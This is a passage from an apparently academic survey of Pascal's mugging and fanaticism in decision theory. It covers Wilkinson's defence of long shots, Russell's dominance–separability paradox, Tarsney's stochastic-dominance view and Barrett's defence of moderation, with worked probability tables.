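Suppose a hallucination of an open sky has a degree of abnormality of 3, an honest Matrix Lord who opens the sky has a degree of 6, and you may ignore anything above 4. Before the sky opens, you can ignore the mugger's promise. Afterwards, if we apply the formula to evidence, you subtract 3 from both degrees, because the open sky is only as abnormal as its least abnormal explanation. The hallucination now has a degree of 0 and the honest Matrix Lord a degree of 3, so you can no longer ignore the promise.

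With slightly different numbers, you never would. If the honest Matrix Lord hypothesis started at 8, the evidence in the sky would lower that only to 5, and further wonders would make no difference as long as a hallucination explained them equally well. Like the listener, you would then never change your decision. Whether evidence can change it depends on the gap between the two explanations and on where you put the threshold, and Smith's theory specifies neither.

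Kaczmarek's rule gives a clearer answer. He says that watching the man save people by magic would compel him to scrap his model of the world. Suppose the open sky raises your credence in models with Matrix Lords to one in a thousand, which is too high to ignore. The promise to save 3↑↑↑3 lives may still be extremely improbable within those models, as snow in Los Angeles is within the models we believe now, but you would have to give the promise its full expected value. If you value lives without limit, the mugger could ask for everything you own, and the rule would give you no grounds for refusing.

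## Accepting long shots, and rules weaker than expected utility

A limit on utility or a rule for ignoring small probabilities can block the mugger's argument, but each also leads to strange choices in other cases. Some philosophers conclude that we should accept fanaticism instead. Fanaticism follows from expected utility theory if utility has no upper limit, but it also follows from weaker principles, so giving up expected utility theory isn't enough to avoid it.

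### A planet nobody can reach

Suppose one option, Safe, is certain to produce one happy life. Another, Risky, has a 0.19 chance of producing ten happy lives and otherwise produces none. Stochastic dominance doesn't rank them, because Safe is more likely to produce at least one life and Risky is more likely to produce at least two.

Now imagine a distant planet that you can't affect. It has no inhabitants in the cases where Risky would succeed. In the other cases it has between one and nine happy inhabitants, and each number has a probability of 0.09.

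| Probability | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.09 | … | 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 |
| Risky | 10 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| Planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 9 |
| Safe and planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 10 |
| Risky and planet | 10 | 1 | 2 | … | 9 |

Once we count the planet, either choice guarantees at least one life. The chance of at least two is 0.81 with Safe and 0.91 with Risky, and the chance of ten is 0.09 with Safe and 0.19 with Risky. For every number of lives from two to ten, the chance of getting at least that many is 0.10 higher with Risky, so Risky with the planet stochastically dominates Safe with the planet. By separability, a planet you can't affect shouldn't change how you rank your options, so Risky must be better than Safe even if the planet doesn't exist.

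Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, presents the argument in this form, following a proof by Russell. A chance of 0.19 is hardly tiny, but the recipe works for any probability. Let Risky have a chance p of producing N lives, and let the planet have from 1 to N − 1 inhabitants, with equal chances, whenever Risky fails. Risky then comes out dominant if p is larger than each of those equal chances:

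p > (1 − p) / (N − 1)

This simplifies to pN > 1. A one-in-a-million chance beats one sure life once the prize exceeds a million lives, and a chance of 10^−20 does so once the prize exceeds 10^20 lives. If the sure good is a thousand lives, the prize must be a thousand times larger in each case. Expected utility gives the same condition for someone with linear utility, although the argument never multiplies a probability by a value.

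Beckstead and Thomas give a related argument that doesn't need stochastic dominance. A 0.999 chance of saving nine lives is surely better than a 0.001 chance of saving one. Suppose the first option succeeds in exactly the cases where the second fails, and a distant planet has one inhabitant in those cases and none otherwise. Counting the planet, you are choosing between a 0.999 chance of ten lives and one life for certain. If the planet makes no difference to which option is better, as separability requires, the 0.999 chance of ten lives is better. This is the devil's first exchange, with lives in place of years. The same construction supports each of his later exchanges, so separability rules out timidity.

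### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson accepts the conclusion in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020). In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is better, however small that chance is.

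Wilkinson gives little weight to the intuition that accepting long shots is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes are a reason to distrust our reactions to one chance in a hundred, but they don't show that our reaction to one in a googolplex is also wrong, so he still needs his positive arguments.

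One of these concerns scale. Suppose you would save 1,000 lives for certain rather than take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number. If you would give up a smaller sure good, such as saving one life, for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving enough lives, then multiplying every number of lives by 1,000 reverses your choice, although the two decisions have the same structure. Bounded utility has this result. If you wouldn't give up any sure good, however small, for such a chance, then your preferences must change abruptly somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty. There are two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even the most trivial prize at the higher one. Rules that ignore small probabilities tend to have this result.

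Wilkinson's best-known argument adapts an old objection to the view that we should maximise average welfare. On that view, whether to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives affect the average. Bounded utility has a similar consequence for charity. Suppose n lives have a utility of n / (n + 10^9), and a charity can either save a billion people for certain or take an even chance of saving ten billion. If nobody else has ever lived, the sure option has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble an expected utility of about 0.45. But if 500 million people lived happily in ancient Egypt, the sure option adds only about 0.27 and the gamble about 0.29, so a donor would need to know about ancient Egypt before deciding.

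Some ways of rejecting fanaticism avoid this. They satisfy a principle that Wilkinson calls Background Independence, by which adding the same known amount of value to every outcome never changes a ranking. He argues that they still have trouble when the amount is unknown. Let B be the value of everything you can't affect, and let t be any level of total value. Suppose Safe adds v for certain, while Risky has a chance ε of adding an enormous amount, whatever B turns out to be. Safe lifts the total to t only if B falls short of t by v or less. Risky lifts it to t in a fraction ε of all the cases where B falls short, leaving aside shortfalls too big even for its prize. Risky is therefore at least as likely to reach t if

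P(B falls short of t by v or less) ≤ ε × P(B falls short of t)

When B is uncertain enough and extreme values of B aren't too rare, this holds at every level, and Risky becomes dominant. Wilkinson's example is a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has much thicker tails. Risky is dominant if the distribution's scale, a measure of its width, is at least v/ε. If v is one life and ε is one in a million, a scale of a million lives is enough.

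Suppose B is the value of life in the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know even less than they do about Egypt. An opponent of fanaticism who accepts dominance has to choose Risky while B is uncertain. But if years of digging revealed the exact value of B, they would no longer prefer Risky, by Background Independence, whatever that value was. They know in advance that learning B would end their preference for Risky, yet they must choose Risky until they learn it. (B has to be independent of the gamble here, unlike the planet, because otherwise the digging would also reveal whether Risky would succeed.) Wilkinson calls this more absurd than fanaticism.

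Fanaticism concerns a fixed probability and a growing prize. So even if Wilkinson is right, whether you should pay the mugger depends on how the probability that he will keep his promise changes as he promises more. If you think it never falls below some positive number, you should hand over five dollars for a large enough promise, and much more for a larger one. But if it falls as fast as the promise grows, as it does under the leverage penalty, a fanatic can refuse too.

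### A dime and a penny

The principles behind these arguments also cause trouble for fanatics. Russell shows that stochastic dominance and separability contradict each other once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes.

Someone flips a dime until it lands heads. The full St Petersburg gamble produces 2 happy lives if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. A reduced version has the same probabilities but produces one life fewer in each case (1, 3, 7 and so on). The full gamble therefore dominates the reduced one. By separability, full gambles on Earth and on a distant planet must then together be better than two reduced gambles.

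But we can arrange the reduced gambles so that this is false. We also flip a penny once. If it lands heads, the reduced gamble on Earth produces one life, and the one on the planet produces twice as many lives as a full gamble would have, minus one. If it lands tails, the results are the other way around.

| Penny | Heads | Heads | Heads | … | Tails | Tails | Tails | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
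| Flips of the dime | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Full gamble, Earth | 2 | 4 | 8 | … | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
| Full gamble, planet | 2 | 4 | 8 | … | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
| **Total, full** | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Reduced gamble, Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 3 | 7 | 15 | … |
| Reduced gamble, planet | 3 | 7 | 15 | … | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
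| **Total, reduced** | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

Each reduced gamble has the right probabilities. For example, the one on Earth produces one life half the time, three lives a quarter of the time, and seven lives an eighth of the time. Yet in every column, the two full gambles produce the same total as the two reduced ones. The two full gambles are therefore both better than the two reduced ones and exactly as good as them.

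Nobody can build such an example from gambles with finite expected values, because two reduced gambles would then produce two fewer lives on average than two full ones. Richer number systems, such as Ord's hyperreals, don't remove the contradiction, because it depends only on how we rank the gambles, not on the values we give them.

Russell keeps dominance, since he doubts there is any point in ranking gambles if a gamble that is sure to turn out better might not be the better one. Separability in its general form then has to go, unless value works differently from how the example assumes. He considers what could replace it:

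- **Finite separability.** We could apply the principle only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. This is consistent with dominance, and the argument about Safe and Risky still goes through. But the reason for accepting separability was that distant events seem irrelevant to our choices, and that reason has nothing to do with how many outcomes there are.
- **A limit for each region.** The example assumes that a large enough gain in one place can always make up for a loss in another. If the value of each galaxy has its own upper limit, this fails, and both dominance and full separability can be true. Fanaticism is then false. But moving happy people from one galaxy to another could make the world better or worse.

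Kosonen notes that Wilkinson has defended ignoring distant events only if they are statistically independent of your own gamble. This rule doesn't apply to the example, because the same coins determine what happens in both places, but together with dominance it still leads to fanaticism.

These repairs help the mugger less than they seem to. Under a complexity penalty, paying him and refusing him both have infinitely many possible outcomes, so a principle limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes doesn't apply to the victim's actual choice.

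The Indus Valley argument has a worse problem, because its premises are inconsistent. It relies on the principle that if you wouldn't prefer A to B after learning the answer to some question, whatever the answer, you shouldn't prefer A to B now. Fanatics violate this principle. They prefer a slightly improved St Petersburg gamble to an ordinary one but, like Lin, would swap any result of the improved gamble for a fresh ordinary one.

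Russell finds a weaker argument that survives. With a few further assumptions, Background Independence and a finite form of the sure-thing principle imply fanaticism about goods or about evils, but not necessarily both. For example, suppose n happy lives have a utility of −2^−n. As n grows, this rises from −1 towards an upper limit of 0. Adding one life to every outcome halves all the utilities, so rankings stay the same. But if we count miserable lives as negative values of n, 20 of them have a utility of −2^20, and there is no lower limit. A risk of 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million, of 40 miserable lives is then slightly worse than 20 miserable lives for certain. Someone with these preferences could refuse Bostrom's mugger, who offers happiness, but would give in to Yudkowsky's first mugger if he threatened enough misery instead of death.

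Russell thinks each consistent position on fanaticism is strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them.

### Requiring only dominance

Tarsney's proposal to replace expected utility with stochastic dominance asks much less of people. It forbids only those options that another option dominates.

This looks far too permissive, since dominance doesn't even require you to prefer a 90% chance of saving a thousand people to saving one for certain. Tarsney's answer uses the same mathematics as Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley. If you care about the total value of the world, that total includes a part you can't affect and are always uncertain about. With enough of this background uncertainty, an option with a higher expected value dominates the alternatives, so you are required to choose it. But the smaller the probability of success, the more uncertainty this takes.

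In a 2026 book, Tarsney gives a rough formula for the case where the possible prize is astronomically large. A long shot dominates a sure gain if its probability of success is greater than about

sure gain / spread of background value

where the spread is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. He argues that our uncertainty about past lives on Earth alone comes to at least billions of human lives. With a spread of 10^9 lives, an astronomical prize dominates one sure life if its probability is above about one in a billion.

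Suppose again that five dollars would save a thousandth of a life elsewhere. The threshold for paying the mugger is then 10^−3 / 10^9, or 10^−12. If you give his story a probability of 10^−20, you may keep your money, whatever he promises. If the sky opens and the probability rises to 10^−8, you must pay if he promises enough. These results match those from the bounded curve, but they don't require a limit on utility.

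But the protection weakens as your ignorance grows. Counting other animals makes the spread much wider, and possible life elsewhere could widen it further. With a spread of more than 10^17 lives, even a probability of 10^−20 would oblige you to pay. Whether you may keep five dollars would then depend on how uncertain you are about life in other galaxies, which is odd, and someone who accepts separability will deny that it can depend on this.

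Where the threshold is low enough, dominance gives plausible results. Tarsney thinks it probably requires us to vote even when the chance of deciding a national election is small, if voting has the higher expected value. But you could also be carrying an unknown disease that will wipe out humanity if you pass it on. To maximise expected value, you might have to avoid restaurants for life and wear full protective clothing to work. Tarsney thinks the risk is too slight, compared with the sacrifice, for dominance to require this.

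However, the rule never forbids taking the long shot. Below the threshold, it permits you either to pay the mugger or to refuse him. Russell calls this rejection of fanaticism half-hearted.

### The same chances for everybody

Tarsney's book also examines what he considers the most compelling argument for fanaticism. The argument starts from the idea that two options are equally good if they give every possible person the same prospects.

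In one thought experiment, there are a million groups of 1,000 possible people. Under the first plan, a lottery picks one group, and only its members will exist and have happy lives. Under the second, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all the groups will exist, making a billion happy people, and otherwise none will. Each possible person has a one-in-a-million chance of a happy life under either plan, so the plans should be equally good. The first guarantees 1,000 happy people, which is better than guaranteeing 999. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion happy people is therefore also better than guaranteeing 999. With more groups, the same argument applies to probabilities as small as we like.

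Tarsney is not persuaded, partly because the principle about individuals' prospects, like separability, conflicts with even a very weak form of dominance when there are infinitely many outcomes. He also doubts that there are facts about which person in one possible world is the same as a person in another. Without such facts, we can't compare one individual's prospects under two plans.

Tarsney adds a case with finitely many outcomes. A black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two spacecraft. Two theories of physics are equally likely. If the first is true, only the first design will work, and the universe contains millions of other civilisations. If the second is true, only the second design will work, and the universe is otherwise almost certainly lifeless. Everyone has the same prospects whichever design we choose. But he thinks it reasonable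 to prefer the second, because civilisation would then very likely survive somewhere.

That seems right to anyone who cares whether the universe contains any civilisation, but a strict utilitarian who only adds up lives has no reason to share the preference. So the example shows what someone has to reject to resist the argument, but it is less likely to persuade a person who already finds the individualist principle obvious.

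### Four lives, then one

Opponents of fanaticism also face a difficulty, because small probabilities usually enter our choices as slight changes to a chance that is already substantial. A voter, for example, slightly raises her candidate's chance of winning rather than turning certain defeat into a tiny chance of victory. Anyone who objects to fanaticism should presumably also refuse to give up a large sure benefit to raise the chance of paradise from 50% to 50% plus 10^−20.

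Tarsney calls the corresponding principle General Anti-Fanaticism. Under it, there is some sure improvement that you should always prefer to a small enough shift in probability, whatever the outcomes and however likely they already are. He proves that the principle leads to circular preferences if every outcome could be better and you prefer a better outcome to a worse one when both are certain.

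To keep the example short, suppose there are four equally likely cases, and you would always rather save one extra life in every case than any number of extra lives in only one case. The table shows how many people survive in each case.

| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

At the start, 0, 3, 2 and 1 people survive in cases 1 to 4. You can save one more person in every case, which gives B, or four more in case 1 only, which gives A. Under your rule, you prefer B. The same reasoning for cases 2, 3 and 4 makes you prefer C to B, D to C and A to D. Your preferences form a cycle, although all four options give the same probabilities of the same results. With a limit of one in a million instead of 1/4, the cycle would take a million cases and a million steps.

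Bounded utility and tail discounting avoid the circle because they don't satisfy the general principle. Both sometimes require you to give up a substantial sure benefit for a tiny increase in a probability that was already high. Tarsney describes a rule, based on comparing two options percentile by percentile, that never requires this, but it produces circular preferences. The circle is long enough to be hard to exploit, but he still considers the circularity a serious drawback.

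### A range of permitted attitudes

Tarsney finds strong objections on both sides and concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to long shots. You may maximise the expected value of any bounded utility function that rises with value, however high or low its limits. You may also have no settled preference about some long shots. Rationality rules out policies that are fanatical without limit and policies that satisfy General Anti-Fanaticism.

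Having no preference between two options differs from being indifferent between them. Russell gives the example of choosing between a moving one-person show and a three-day hike in the mountains. If you can't rank them, adding a free sticker to one won't settle the matter. This seems to let you lose out, because you might choose the hike over the show with a sticker, and later swap the hike for the show without one.

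Tarsney avoids this by treating preferences as a kind of intention. A rational person mustn't intend a course of action if another available course dominates it. So once you have passed up the show with the sticker, you must intend not to accept the same show without it. Your earlier choices therefore fill in some of the gaps in your preferences.

The same requirement rules out unlimited fanaticism. Suppose Lin holds a slightly improved St Petersburg ticket and knows that, after seeing the result, she can swap it for an ordinary ticket. If she plans to swap whatever the result, her plan amounts to choosing the ordinary ticket, and keeping the improved one dominates that. So there must be some result she doesn't definitely intend to swap, but she needn't decide in advance which. She may still rank any finite list of options exactly by expected value. An opponent of fanaticism has less freedom,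 because a finite list is enough to produce the circle of preferences.

The victim of the mugging may therefore pay or refuse, unless background uncertainty makes one of these choices dominant. She can't commit herself to paying at any probability, however small, as long as the prize is large enough. But the devil's series of exchanges is finite, so she may accept them all, as expected value recommends, or stop along the way. Tarsney acknowledges the worry that this offers too little guidance. His view will also disappoint anyone who was sure that paying would be a mistake, because it allows that people with different attitudes can rationally pay.

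### In defence of refusing

Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, holds that we should stay confident that fanaticism is wrong. Wilkinson concluded that "the cure is worse than the disease", but Barrett replies that few alternatives to fanaticism could be worse than fanaticism itself. He doesn't commit to one decision theory, but he is most attracted to a form of discounting that applies to the difference your choice makes.

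Suppose a charity can save 1,000 lives for certain, while speculative research has a 10^−18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. Tail discounting favours the charity. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that 10^27 people will live happily whatever you do. An outcome that good is no longer improbable enough to ignore, so tail discounting now favours the research. Barrett's preferred rule compares each option with what would have happened anyway and ignores the tails of that difference. The research still has only a 10^−18 chance of making a difference, so this rule favours the charity. Under the same rule, you would also refuse a mugger who offers to add 10^−16 to a one-in-a-million chance of happiness that you already have.

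This rule must violate stochastic dominance. If the probability of success in the planet argument is 10^−18 and the prize is 10^27 lives, someone who considers only the difference they make will choose Safe, even though Risky combined with the planet stochastically dominates Safe combined with the planet. The rule's verdicts also depend on what counts as the starting point. If each new option becomes the starting point for the next choice, someone who follows the rule with a threshold above one in a million will go around the million-step version of Tarsney's circle.

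In reply to the planet argument, Barrett argues that Russell's contradiction makes the conflict between dominance and separability a problem for everyone, so fanatics can't use that conflict against moderates in particular. This reply works against anyone who relies on fully general separability, but it is less effective against someone who defends one of the restricted versions, which are consistent with dominance and still imply fanaticism.

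Barrett also has to explain where the devil's series of exchanges goes wrong. Bottomley and Williamson (2025), who also oppose fanaticism, observe that its opponents can deny that a large enough prize always makes up for a slight loss of probability. Barrett tries to explain why this denial seems so implausible. He thinks a bigger prize can make up for a slight loss as long as both probabilities are large enough to matter, and that the boundary between probabilities that matter and those that don't is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet a single grain isn't one. In the same way, no slight loss ever seems to make a probability negligible, although some probabilities clearly are.

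The explanation accounts for our reluctance to name a step at which to stop, and for the abrupt change in preferences that Wilkinson objected to. Barrett accepts that his view is still timid, since somewhere in the vague region no prize is large enough. On his view, someone facing the mugger should refuse if the story's probability is clearly negligible, however many lives the mugger promises. Barrett doesn't say how low that is, so the victim of a more believable mugger might be unsure what to do.
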